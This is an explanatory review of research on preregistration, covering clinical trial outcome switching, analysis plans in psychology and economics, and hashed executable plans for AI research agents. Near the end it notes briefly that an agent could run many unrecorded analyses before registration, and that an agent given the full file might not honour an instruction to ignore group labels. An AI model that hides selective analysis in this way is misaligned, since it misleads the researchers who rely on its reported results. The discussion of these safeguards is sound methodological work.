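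Later counts are similar or somewhat lower. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review, cites a 2017 study that found outcome switching in 39 of 216 cancer trials (18%) and a review of 27 studies that found discrepancies in primary outcomes in a median of 31% of trials. A 2024 study of stroke trials found that papers with negative findings tended to omit registered outcomes, while papers with positive findings tended to add new ones.

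The *COMPare* project (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of late 2015 and tried to correct the record where outcomes were misreported. The team compared each report with the protocol from before the trial or, if no such protocol was public, with the registry entry. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the researchers had declared the change. This follows CONSORT, reporting guidelines that allow changes as long as the paper discloses and explains them. All five journals were listed as CONSORT endorsers.

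Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy. The team sent the journal a correction letter about each of them.

| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
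| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

A trial could count toward the 87% without having reached a false conclusion. The *New England Journal* reported nearly all primary outcomes correctly and still received 20 letters, because its papers left out about half of the registered secondary outcomes and added others. Across the five journals, 13 of the 67 trials (19%) failed to report a primary outcome anywhere. The papers also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without identifying them as new. Goldacre and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether any particular switch misled readers, so their data don't show how often one did.

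### How the journals replied

The *BMJ* posted the letters it received as online comments and issued a formal correction to one trial report. *Annals* also published the letters, but its editors disputed the method and wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". *The Lancet* printed most of its letters after an average delay of 150 days, usually beside a reply from the trial's researchers, and did not answer when the team asked for the editors' view.

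*JAMA* and the *New England Journal* rejected every letter from the COMPare team. Both said they lacked space for all the registered outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with the number of unregistered outcomes they printed. *JAMA* said that errors in registry entries were more a matter for the people who run the registries. The *New England Journal* said that any interested reader could compare the paper with the registration and the protocol. That comparison took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial.

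The *Annals* editors had a point when they complained that registry entries are often vague or outdated, since Ying and colleagues found that few registered outcomes have complete definitions. Researchers also sometimes have good reasons to change an outcome during a trial, but they should still disclose the change, and they declared only 13.7% of the new outcomes in their papers as new. Errors by Goldacre and colleagues don't explain the figures either. They published all their coding sheets for others to check and learned of two mistakes among 756 discrepancies.

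### Comparing the registry with the report

Registration lets anyone check a trial for switched outcomes and missing results, but few people have the time or the duty to do so. ClinicalTrials.gov staff review whether an entry contains the required information. Journal editors decide what to print, and the replies to COMPare suggest that some of them don't regard comparing a paper with its registry entry as their job. This may explain part of the difference between the studies of registration. The heart institute took a direct part in designing most of its trials and had an interest in seeing the planned outcomes reported, while an ordinary trial may have no reader with that interest. Thaler, Kien and colleagues (2015), in *Inadequate use and regulation of interventions against publication bias decreases their effectiveness*, came to a similar view after reviewing 38 studies.

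Software could do much of the reading. Ying and colleagues had language models compare the outcomes that researchers registered before 150 trials with those in the latest entries, which included posted results. Human raters, who made the same comparison as a reference, found that 19.7% of the original outcomes had disappeared and that 34.2% of the outcomes in the latest entries were additions. The share that disappeared was 26.7% among trials that the 2007 law covers, 16.8% among other trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health and 13.4% among the rest, although each group contained only 50 trials. The models identified 96.1% of the missing outcomes and 97.9% of the added ones, and cost between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial. A person then needed about 27 minutes to check the output for each trial, far less than the COMPare team spent.

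These models are old and current ones would probably do better, but the method has limits that a better model won't remove. It compares two versions of a registry entry, so it misses any outcome that researchers switch between the registry and the journal article. It also doesn't show whether researchers made a change before or after they saw the data, which matters most for false positives. And many of the changes that Ying and colleagues recorded were harmless, because researchers had only added detail to a vague definition.

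Missing results are much easier to detect than switched outcomes, because a computer can find them from the completion date and an empty results field alone. They were still common in 2026, 19 years after Congress passed the law, so detection is not the obstacle. On 30 March 2026 the FDA (2026) wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 registered trials that appeared to lack required results or had not completed the registry's quality review. The trials without results made up 29.6% of those the agency analysed, according to King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026), though the FDA did not disclose which years it had examined. The messages asked for voluntary compliance.

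Registration is usually harder to enforce outside medicine, since psychologists and economists have no equivalent of the FDA to fine them. Automatically comparing papers with their registrations would help there too, and it may become essential if AI systems start to register studies faster than people can read the entries. But COMPare showed that journals may not act on the results. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* published none of the 31 letters they received reporting its comparisons. The editors would have responded the same way to an automated check unless they had agreed in advance to act on what it found.

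## Preregistration and Registered Reports in psychology and economics

Psychologists and economists mostly decide for themselves whether to preregister and how much detail to give. The record behind a "preregistered" paper may be a few lines in an online form or a long plan that referees approved before anyone collected data. Researchers testing whether preregistration reduces false findings have studied different versions of it, which partly explains why their results differ.

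### What each form commits researchers to

The lightest form of preregistration is a short registration. The American Economic Association opened a registry for randomised trials in 2013, and since January 2018 its journals have required authors to register any field experiment they submit. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, describe the compulsory fields as "skeletal". Authors must name their main outcomes but can do so loosely. A short registration records that a study exists, but authors can still choose exclusions, control variables and regressions after they see the data.

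Authors can attach a pre-analysis plan in the last field of the form, and about half do. A plan commits them to particular hypotheses, variables, exclusion rules and regressions. Psychologists usually use "preregistration" to mean such a plan, while economists often use it for the short form alone. The registry does not vet the plans, and a plan binds only its authors. An editor can still reject the paper because the result is null, and the authors can still leave it unpublished.

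A Registered Report commits the journal as well as the researchers. The researchers submit their question, methods and analysis plan before they collect data, and referees can ask for changes to the design while they are still easy to make. If the editor is satisfied, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result. After the data are collected, the referees check that the researchers followed the plan or explained their departures from it. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) date the format to a 2012 proposal. They write that if journals prefer some results to others, a strategic researcher will run many small studies and report the most persuasive ones. The format is meant to remove that incentive. The psychologist Martin Johnson had suggested much the same arrangement in the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in 1975.

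### How specific the plans are

A plan can only restrict choices that it mentions. Ofosu and Posner (2021), in *Pre-Analysis Plans*, read 195 plans that economists and political scientists registered between 2011 and 2016. They judged a variable clear if two programmers, each preparing it from the plan without asking any questions, would get the same result, a test they borrowed from the economist Benjamin Olken.

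| What the plan had to specify | Plans that did |
|---|---|
| The treatment or main explanatory variable | 93% |
| The hypotheses, including the direction of the effect | 90% |
| The main outcome | 77% |
| The statistical model | 68% |
| How to calculate standard errors | 37% |
| What to do about missing data or participants who drop out | 25% |
| What to do if the treatment and control groups differ at the start | 20% |
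| What to do about participants who don't follow their assigned treatment | 13% |
| What to do about outliers | 8% |

The plans stated clearly what the researchers wanted to know but were poor at explaining how they would handle messy data. In many, the researchers promised to control for things like "wealth" or "demographic characteristics", and in 44% of plans the coders couldn't tell how many control variables there would be. A plan with these gaps still leaves a lot of room for p-hacking.

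Some plans listed too many hypotheses. Nearly half had more than ten, and 8% had more than fifty. Among plans with more than five, only 29% included a commitment to correct for multiple tests. A researcher can register forty hypotheses and discuss only the three that worked, and those three still count as preregistered.

Just over half of the plans had a clear hypothesis, outcome and treatment, and a precise model. Ofosu and Posner view this favorably, since the alternative was no plan at all. The plans are also early, though 45% date from 2016, and later ones may be better.

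Short registrations are even vaguer. When Brodeur and colleagues compared economists' registrations with the published articles, about a third of the estimates concerned outcomes that the registration did not describe. Vague registrations covered slightly more of the estimates than specific ones (74% against 68%), but almost any measure fits a registered outcome such as "health outcomes".

### Whether papers follow their plans

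Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined every article that *Psychological Science* published with a "Preregistered" badge from February 2015 to November 2017. They excluded 11 of the 38 preregistration plans because they could not tell which document was the final plan or because the plan lacked basic details such as a sample size or a statistical analysis. They compared the other 27 plans with the published studies.

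Two studies followed their plans completely and one disclosed every deviation. Each of the other 24 had at least one deviation that was not fully disclosed. The most common undisclosed changes were to the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding participants (12 studies). Fourteen studies reported analyses that were not in the plan, and only three of those studies disclosed all the unplanned analyses.

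The count includes trivial departures. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited an extra child by mistake and said so. On the other hand, Claesen and colleagues recorded no deviation whenever they had a reasonable doubt, and vague plans often left them in doubt. They didn't test whether the undisclosed changes had made results significant, so their figures show that a preregistration badge is a poor guide to what researchers did, but not how many findings were false.

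Later checks of larger samples found similar problems. van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues examined 300 psychology studies and found that the preregistered plans often lacked methodological detail and that undisclosed deviations were common. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes an analysis in which 15 of 92 published preregistered studies had fully followed their plans.

Economists and political scientists also drop hypotheses. Of the 195 plans that Ofosu and Posner read, 93 had led to a public paper. Of these papers, 61% reported all their main hypotheses, and the median paper left out a quarter of all the hypotheses in its plan. New hypotheses were tested in 18% of the papers, usually without saying that they were new. The statistical model differed from the planned one in 14 papers, and only one of them mentioned the change.

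Editors and referees sometimes ask for cuts and additions, so authors aren't responsible for every mismatch between plan and paper. But few referees seem to look at the plans. Ofosu and Posner surveyed researchers in two networks that run field experiments, and 39% said a journal referee had mentioned their plan at least once. Only 28% of those who wrote plans had ever submitted one with the paper. Of the 664 people contacted, 155 responded, and they were probably more interested in preregistration than those who didn't.

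### Positive results in psychology

If preregistration prevents p-hacking, preregistered studies should support their hypotheses less often than other studies. The difference is largest for Registered Reports. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (*An Excess of Positive Results*, 2021) found that 44% of Registered Reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of a random sample of 152 ordinary articles.

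The 96% support rate is hard to explain without selection. Even if every hypothesis in those articles were true, tests that detect a true effect 80% of the time would support only 80% of them, and many psychology studies have less power than that. The 44% rate for Registered Reports is harder to interpret, because researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt, which would often go unsupported even without p-hacking. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, compared Registered Reports with closely matched standard articles and also found fewer supported hypotheses, so differences in subject matter probably don't explain the whole gap. However, matching on subject doesn't account for how confident the researchers were beforehand.

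Registered Reports restrict the analysis, stop journals from rejecting papers for null results, and let referees improve the design, so a comparison with ordinary articles measures the combined effect of all three.

*Preregistration in practice* (2023) compared 193 psychology studies that had earned a preregistration badge or prize with 193 ordinary studies on related topics from the same years. It excluded Registered Reports. The share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies (an average correlation of 0.29, against 0.36), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.175).

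Two earlier comparisons, by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues, mixed Registered Reports with ordinary preregistered studies. Their results mostly fall in between.

| Comparison | What the preregistered group contained | Positive results, preregistered | Positive results, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel, Schijen and Lakens | Registered Reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both | 48% | 66% |
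| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both | 64% | 79% |
| *Preregistration in practice* | No Registered Reports | 69% | 68% |

The table doesn't establish that Registered Reports work and plain preregistration doesn't. The share for ordinary articles runs from 66% to 96% across four samples of the same literature, largely because the researchers counted different things. Scheel and colleagues took the first hypothesis in each article and counted partial support as support. In *Preregistration in practice*, the researchers counted the results that matched registered hypotheses in the preregistered studies, but nearly every result in the ordinary studies, because they expected to have trouble telling which hypothesis was the main one. Authors have less reason to p-hack a minor result than the main one, so counting minor results would lower the share for ordinary studies and could hide a real difference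 between them and preregistered studies.

That comparison found clearer differences in study design. Of the preregistered studies, 55% based their sample size on a power analysis (a calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size), compared with 23% of the others. The median sample was 216 people in the preregistered studies and 116 in the others. Larger samples detect more true effects, which could offset a drop in false positives and leave the total share of positive results unchanged. But that share still did not differ between the two groups after controlling for sample size.

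Writing a plan may improve a study by making people think about it earlier. Eight in ten researchers in Ofosu and Posner's survey said drafting a plan had led them to refine their methods. This benefit doesn't depend on anyone checking the plan later, but it doesn't stop a researcher who wants to report selectively.

### Test statistics from economics experiments

Brodeur and colleagues looked for p-hacking in 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles that reported randomised experiments in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. They counted 83 of the articles as preregistered, meaning the authors registered the trial before it ended, and 44 of these had a pre-analysis plan.

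One of their methods, the caliper test, compares results that barely reach significance with results that barely miss it. A z-statistic, roughly an estimate divided by its standard error, is significant at the 5% level if its absolute value is above 1.96, and p-hacking leaves a pile-up of results just above that threshold. Among results within 0.5 of the threshold, the share that were significant was 2 percentage points lower in preregistered articles than in the others, a difference well within chance (p = 0.449). These figures imply a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so a modest benefit remains possible.

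Another method estimates how much more likely journals are to publish a significant result than a non-significant one.

| Articles | Number | How much likelier a significant result is to be published |
|---|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 231 | 1.67 times |
| Preregistered | 83 | 1.65 times |
| Preregistered with a plan | 44 | 1.38 times |
| Preregistered without a plan | 39 | 2.09 times |

Registration alone made no visible difference, but articles with a plan looked better than registered articles without one. The caliper test results were consistent with this near the 5% threshold, where the share of significant results was about 10 percentage points lower in articles with a plan than in registered articles without one. There was no such gap at the 10% threshold.

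Brodeur and colleagues conclude that preregistration helps when it includes a plan, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. On the caliper test, they found no significant difference between articles with a plan and *unregistered* articles. Much of the apparent benefit comes from the 39 articles in the last row, which look worse than unregistered articles. A short registration is unlikely to cause p-hacking, so these authors or their projects probably differed in some other way. Some may have registered only because a journal asked them to, or because they wanted the credibility without the constraint. Brodeur and colleagues raise the second possibility but have no data on motives.

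Their own study shows how easily an analysis can go beyond its plan. They posted a plan after collecting the test statistics and before recording which articles were preregistered. They added the comparison between articles with and without plans later, at the suggestion of colleagues and seminar audiences. They say so in the paper and ask readers to treat that comparison as exploratory.

There was also less p-hacking to remove than in other kinds of economics. Across the whole sample, a significant result was 1.65 times as likely to be published as an insignificant one. In earlier work with the same method, members of the team found a ratio of 4.72 for studies that use instrumental variables, a technique for estimating causal effects without an experiment. Preregistration might do more good in those studies, but it is rare there, and the data often exist before anyone writes a plan.

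### Who preregisters, and which studies

In all these comparisons, researchers chose whether to preregister, and as with clinical trials, the more careful ones may have been more likely to do it. Ofosu and Posner point out that the same researchers preregister some projects and not others, so comparing each researcher's preregistered projects with their other projects would not fully solve the problem. A researcher might preregister a simple test of a clear hypothesis but not a messy project, where a plan would have restricted them more.

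Brodeur and colleagues measured some of these differences. Articles in the five most prestigious economics journals were 25 percentage points more likely to be preregistered, and solo authors were much less likely to preregister. Authors' experience made no clear difference. The team's caliper tests adjust for several such features, but not for how confident authors were in their hypothesis or how much they needed a significant result.

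Selection could also lower the share of positive results among preregistered studies. If researchers mostly preregister when they expect sceptical readers, for example because their hypothesis is surprising, preregistered studies would test more false hypotheses. A lower share of positive results would then be weak evidence of reduced p-hacking.

*NSF Science of Science proposal* (2022), from the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes preregistration, sets out a randomised trial of Registered Reports. Such a trial could show whether the format itself changes the results that researchers report, because chance would decide who used it. Until such a trial has results, the existing studies are better evidence about how people use preregistration than about its effects. They show fairly well that plans are often vague and that authors often depart from them without saying so. Registered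 Reports also contain many more null results than ordinary articles, but nobody has measured how much of the gap is due to the format.

Brodeur and colleagues warn that the link between preregistered plans and credible results might weaken if journals made plans compulsory. Authors who now write plans voluntarily presumably intend to follow them, but authors who had to write one could submit a plan that rules out almost nothing.

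### A retracted paper on rigorous methods

In November 2023 John Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The authors included Brian Nosek, who leads the Center for Open Science, and Leif Nelson, a co-author of *False-Positive Psychology*. Four laboratories each contributed four new findings, using large samples, preregistration and open materials, and then repeated one another's studies. The repeats were significant in the expected direction 86% of the time. In an earlier project that repeated 100 psychology studies, which Claesen and colleagues mention, 97 of the original studies had significant results but only 36 of the repeats did.

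Protzko and colleagues credited the rigorous practices for the high replication rate. But all sixteen findings came from studies that used those practices, so the project had no comparison group. The laboratories might have picked findings that were easy to replicate.

Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, two critics who examined the project's records, found that the laboratories had preregistered their individual studies but not the measures and analyses behind the headline claim about replicability, although the paper stated otherwise. The project had begun as a test of whether effects shrink as researchers repeat a study, and its early plans concerned that question.

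The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Besides the incorrect statement about preregistration, the editors' concerns included that the authors had chosen outcome measures and analyses after they knew the data. The authors agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statement but disputed the other concerns. The referees had not caught the error before publication, and the critics could establish it only because the project had kept dated public records of its original plans.

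## Whether preregistration suits exploratory and iterative analysis

Much research starts without a hypothesis to register. The analyst looks at the data, tries a model, sees where it fails and tries another, and AI research agents often work the same way. Methodologists disagree about whether preregistration helps with such work, starting with why it would help in any study.

### Why the plan should come first

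In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) use "prediction" and "postdiction" for roughly what others call confirmatory and exploratory analysis. Like Gelman and Loken, they argue that a p-value loses its meaning if the data influenced the choice of test. They add that even honest researchers who have seen the results can't reliably report that influence, because hindsight bias makes a result seem expected all along. A dated plan removes the need to rely on memory. It is meant to label exploration, not discourage it, though Nosek and colleagues think a purely exploratory paper should contain no p-values.

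The claim about hindsight is disputed. Hartmut Blank and colleagues, quoted by the critic Mark Rubin in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, wrote in 2026 that reformers had taken it for granted until it became "part of the Open Science folklore". The argument doesn't really need the claim, though, because a researcher with a perfect memory can still run forty analyses and report only one.

Lakens (2019), in *The value of preregistration for psychological science*, gives a different reason for preregistering, based on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of severe testing. A test is severe to the extent that it could have shown the prediction to be false. Preregistration lets other people judge how severe a test was, but does not in itself make the study better or worse. A vague plan is not much use for judging severity. Lakens accepts that the value of preregistration depends on one's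 philosophy of science.

Choi's *Preregistration and Predictivism* reaches a similar conclusion from an older debate about whether predicting a fact supports a theory more than accommodating one already known. Choi argues that everyone who thinks it does has some reason to preregister, though their reasons differ.

### Objections from theory and statistics

Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, reject two claims about the benefits of preregistration. The strong claim is that it solves statistical problems such as multiplicity. They reply that a test is only as informative as the match between the statistical model and the theory, so better statistics do little for a theory that the model represents badly. The weak claim is that writing a plan makes people think harder about their theories and methods, which Szollosi and colleagues see little reason to expect.

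The first reply is right about theories but doesn't deal with selective reporting. In Gelman and Loken's maths-test example, a plan would at least have made the researcher choose in advance whether to look for the effect among men or among women. On the second reply, most researchers in Ofosu and Posner's survey said that drafting a plan had led them to refine their methods. That is some evidence for the weak version, but people who write plans are likely to think well of the practice, and refining a method doesn't in itself improve the theory.

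In *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) object on mathematical grounds to the claim, common among reformers, that a researcher may use data only once in a hypothesis test. They point out that the ordinary t-test breaks this rule, since it estimates both the average and the spread from the same sample. The test is still valid because statisticians worked out how the resulting quantity behaves when there is no effect. They argue that the same can be done for a test whose hypothesis came from the data.

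Suppose a researcher compares two groups, sees that the first has the higher average and only then decides to test for a difference in that direction. A one-sided test at the 5% level normally requires a z-statistic above 1.645. Because she would have tested the other direction if the second group's average had been higher, her real false-positive rate is 10%. She can restore it to 5% by raising the cutoff to 1.96, even though she did not preregister the test.

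Devezer and colleagues simulated a similar case a million times with no real difference between the groups. Tests whose direction was chosen from the data had the correct error rate when they allowed for that choice and twice the stated rate when they didn't. A registered plan can also commit a researcher to a mistake. In another of their simulations, a researcher registered a test that assumes normally distributed data and used it even though the data were not normal. Her error rate exceeded the stated rate at some significance thresholds.

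The mathematics is sound, but the correction requires the analyst to know the rule that led from the data to the test. That rule is obvious in the two-group example, but a researcher who notices a pattern among men, finds it plausible and tests it usually can't say what she would have done with different data. This objection to preregistration may carry more weight for AI agents than for people, because researchers can rerun an agent on altered data to see what it chooses, as Gunsilius and colleagues did with the minimum-wage study.

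Devezer and colleagues also reject the idea that exploratory analysis is a second-class activity with unreliable statistics. They compare exploration to mapping an unknown region and argue that it takes as much rigour as testing a hypothesis. They complain that reformers use "confirmatory" in incompatible ways, to mean any formal test, only preregistered tests, or only valid ones.

Rubin (2025) challenges Lakens's argument. He accepts that preregistration may help readers judge severity in Mayo's sense but argues that it doesn't help them do so in Karl Popper's approach, which centres on theories and makes inflated error rates irrelevant. According to a summary by the philosopher Mariusz Maziarz, Rubin also holds that preregistration helps only if researchers are not allowed to depart from the plan. In earlier work, Rubin argued that readers don't need to know whether researchers made a decision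 before or after seeing the data if the researchers can demonstrate their integrity in other ways.

A good report lets readers check the reasoning, and with the data and code they can test whether the result holds under other analysis choices. But the report can't show them what the researcher left out. For example, each of GPT-6-Luna's minimum-wage analyses looked sound on its own.

### Choosing designs to get new results

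In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz (2026) grants that a good preregistered plan makes a single study more credible but doubts that it helps a whole field. He assumes an ideal plan that covers every step from hypothesis to final report and allows only one reading of each. This leaves no room for p-hacking, but he argues that the literature would still accumulate contradictory findings.

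Maziarz's argument, which uses no equations or simulations, depends on two assumptions. The first is that journals reward novelty, so once they have published a positive result they become more interested in studies that contradict it. The second is that results are fragile, so small and defensible changes to a design or analysis can alter them. If both hold, each team has a reason to register a study that differs from the published ones in the hope of a different answer. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking". For example, a team testing an older antihistamine could compare it with a sugar pill or with a placebo that also causes dry mouth. The second placebo may produce a stronger response in the control group and make the drug look less effective. The team could register either design and follow it exactly.

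The evidence that results are sensitive to study design is fairly strong. Maziarz cites an analysis of 19 social science projects in which differences in study design shifted results about as much as differences in statistical analysis, and more than differences between the populations studied. The evidence that researchers exploit this when planning studies (pre-hacking) is less direct. Early repeats of drug trials contradict the original more often than chance would predict, but selective publication could produce that pattern without any pre-hacking.

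Pre-hacking is also more limited than p-hacking. If a treatment does nothing under any of the designs, a team that commits to one valid design and analysis still has at most a 5% chance of a false positive, however well it knows the field. The team can still exaggerate a real effect, or choose a design whose flaws favour the treatment, as with the sugar pill. Sometimes contradictory findings are informative, and both can be correct. Maziarz mentions trials of the breast-cancer drug trastuzumab that selected patients by a biological marker and found large effects, and a later trial that excluded the patients most likely to benefit and found no significant benefit.

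Maziarz points out that if twenty teams each register a test of a useless treatment, one of them should get a significant result by chance. Nosek and colleagues discuss the same problem within one laboratory, where a researcher who registers everything gets a positive result by chance about once in twenty attempts. They say he must report all twenty. Registering the plans doesn't guarantee that he will, and the problem grows with the number of studies, which AI agents could easily increase. Maziarz's suggestions include testing only treatments with large effects and running every defensible analysis instead of choosing one.

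### Plans for work that changes direction

The practical objection to preregistration comes mostly from people who build models. In the Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency*, a researcher who develops computational models of learning and reasoning expresses reservations about preregistration as a way of showing others what a team did and knew at each stage of a project. If each failed model suggests the next one, a plan written on the first day won't match the study the team ends up running. Bayesian Spectacles' *Don’t Interfere with my Art* recounts a public argument that followed when speakers at a psychology conference suggested that exploratory model building might gain little from preregistration. In 2026 the physiologists Richter, Kiens and Mackey made a similar objection about exploratory experiments in their field.

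Nosek and colleagues offer several ways to plan such work. One is a decision tree, which specifies what the analyst will do under each condition, such as switching to a different test if the data are not normally distributed. A laboratory can also write standard procedures for problems that recur in all its studies. These rules don't make an analysis valid by themselves. A researcher could register a series of exclusion rules and plan to stop at the first one that gives p < 0.05, although readers could at least see this in the registration.

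Each yes-or-no decision can double the number of possible analyses, so six allow 64, and the interesting follow-up questions often depend on the first answers. In a 2015 article, the economist Benjamin Olken counted this among the drawbacks of pre-analysis plans and weighed it against benefits such as greater confidence in the results and protection for researchers whose partners want a particular answer. Nosek and colleagues later conceded in *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* that making decisions before an analysis takes practice.

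Another option is to register in stages. The analyst first registers how she will examine and clean the data, does that, and then registers the model before testing anything. This works only if the first stage reveals nothing about the result. In a long-running survey, researchers can register a plan before each new round, but if people's answers barely change from year to year, the researchers already know much of what they will find.

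Sometimes researchers can't follow their plan. Nosek and colleagues imagine a researcher who planned to test 100 infants but could recruit only 60, some of whom fell asleep, which her plan didn't mention. They advise her to report each change and the reason for it, and claim that this gives "substantially greater confidence" than no plan at all. Devezer and colleagues reply that statistical theory does not support this claim, and that it may encourage people to change their analyses without adjusting the error rate. Disclosing changes doesn't bring the error rate back to 5%, but it lets readers see which results to distrust. The bigger problem is that researchers often don't disclose their changes, as Claesen and colleagues found.

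An analysis plan can also be useful without a prediction. Ledgerwood (2018), in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, distinguishes registering a theoretical prediction, which shows where a hypothesis came from, from registering an analysis plan, which limits false positives. Researchers can do either alone. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* includes the suggestion that exploratory researchers register their data cleaning and analysis steps even if they plan no confirmatory tests. They can still search for patterns, but they can't redefine an outcome or drop participants to strengthen a pattern.

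If new data are easy to collect, researchers may not need to plan the exploration at all. Like Gelman and Loken, Nosek and colleagues suggest exploring first and then repeating the study. A laboratory that runs several experiments a week can register the design and analysis script of an interesting first attempt as the plan for the repeat. Researchers who can't collect more data can set aside some of what they have before they start exploring.

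### Choosing a model after seeing the data

Suppose a school gives extra tutoring to 100 of 200 pupils, chosen by lottery, and then gives all 200 an exam scored from 0 to 20. The analyst plans to compare the two groups with a t-test, but 60 pupils get full marks. The exam was too easy to distinguish the best pupils (a ceiling effect), so she doubts the t-test. She could instead use a test based on ranks, or a model that treats 20 as "20 or more". If she tries all three and reports the one with the smallest p-value, her false-positive rate will exceed 5%.

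A researcher studying test scores could register a cutoff in advance, such as switching to ranks if more than 15% of pupils get full marks. Cutoffs are easy to write down, but *Robust statistical methods and the credibility movement of psychological science* cautions that they are often a poor way to check assumptions. Plots show more, but reading them takes judgment, and knowing the results can bias that judgment.

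A better solution is to let the analyst use her judgment before she knows who had tutoring. A colleague gives her the 200 scores without the group labels. She studies them for as long as she likes, chooses a model, and registers it before she gets the labels.

This protects the p-value even though she has seen the scores. Let Y be the scores and m(Y) the model she chooses after looking at them. If tutoring has no effect on any pupil, Y would have been the same whichever pupils won the lottery. She can therefore redraw the lottery thousands of times by computer and calculate her p-value as the share of draws, counting the real one, in which the chosen statistic is at least as large as the one she observed. For any set of scores,

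Pr(p_m(Y) ≤ α | Y) ≤ α.

The chance of a false positive stays at or below α because the lottery had no influence on her choice of model.

| Decision | When she can fix it | What she may see first |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis, main outcome and significance threshold | Before the pupils take the test | Nothing |
| How to treat pupils who miss the test | Before the pupils take the test | Nothing |
| Which model suits the scores | After the test | All scores, without group labels |
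| What to do if the tutored group's scores are much more spread out | In advance, as a rule, or afterwards as a disclosed change | For a disclosed change, everything |

Hiding the labels doesn't help with the last row, because some problems are visible only when the groups are compared. She can deal with these by registering a method that doesn't assume equal spread, or by reporting the planned analysis beside the revised one. Hiding the labels also depends on the treatment having been assigned by lottery. In a survey where nobody assigned the treatment, the people who received it differ from the others in ways that a model must account for, and scrambling the labels would hide those differences too. Asking an AI agent with access to the complete file to ignore the labels is a weaker safeguard than removing them.

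### Preregistered machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have tried preregistration, although their field relies heavily on trial and error. The organisers of a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, complained that researchers were rewarded for beating the best score on a benchmark and left out failed experiments, so other groups wasted time repeating them. Under the model in NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment*, authors submitted a proposal without results, reviewers judged its reasoning and experimental design, and the authors then ran the experiments.

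The first workshop took place on 11 December 2020, and its proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, came out seven months later with 23 papers. The organisers held a second workshop in 2021. According to *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, authors that year could submit a paper with their results after the conference, and reviewers checked whether they had made a "good-faith attempt" to complete the proposed experiments. This leaves more room for changes than a Registered Report does.

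The 23 papers suggest that at least some teams could work this way. But the contents list doesn't give the number of accepted proposals, so it can't show what share were carried out. It also doesn't show how many of the ideas worked. The organisers summarised the positive and negative results of earlier papers in their *Opening remarks* (2021), but the abstract contains no figures. Even a full count would not show whether preregistration had reduced false claims, because there was no comparison group of ordinary papers.

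Several of the papers, such as *Keypoints-aware Object Detection*, appear from their titles to propose a new method, and this kind of work usually changes most along the way. A plan for such a paper could still fix the datasets, the rival methods and the computing time allowed for tuning each one, while leaving the researchers free to change their own method. It would not stop them from checking their score on the test data after every change. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) lists unintentional re-use of test data among its reasons for proposing preregistration for predictive models. Whether a plan prevents such re-use depends on who controls the test data.

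## Preregistered analysis plans for AI agents

A person who preregisters an analysis writes a document and then has to follow it. With an AI research agent, the plan can be the analysis program itself, along with the agent's instructions and settings. The researcher can file a hash of these files with a registry. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes, so anyone can later check that the program that ran is the one she registered. She can also keep the data on a server that releases them only after the registry has the hash. An executable plan would close many of the gaps that Ofosu and Posner found in human plans, because a program has to do something with outliers and missing values.

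The hash shows when the researcher registered the files but not what happened before. An agent can try forty versions of an analysis before registration, and if nobody records its commands, the final plan will look the same as one written before the agent saw any data.

A complete plan also removes the flexibility that Gunsilius and colleagues consider very useful in an agent. Several proposals therefore let the agent or the researcher explore first and then require a commitment that is meant to be hard to evade.

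### Plans that software enforces

A study can depart from a plan written in ordinary prose even when its author means to follow it. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, studied a way of changing a language model's behaviour by altering its internal signals, and checked the study's registered plan against the code. The plan required that the alteration beat random changes of the same size for a model to be included, but the code never applied this condition. Applying it afterwards removed one case, which did not matter to the main result. The plan also listed possible outcomes that the code could not have produced. Pinto reported these discrepancies voluntarily, and a hash of the plan would not have revealed them.

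Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, describe a project that relied more on software for enforcement. They used language models to help study how provincial calls for research funding changed over the years. They recorded hashes of the protocol, scripts and source files, and a program recomputed the hashes to detect changes. Anyone who wanted to read the data had to register first, and automatic checks rejected incomplete work and logged the attempt. Of the 24 logged attempts, 6 had at least one gap.

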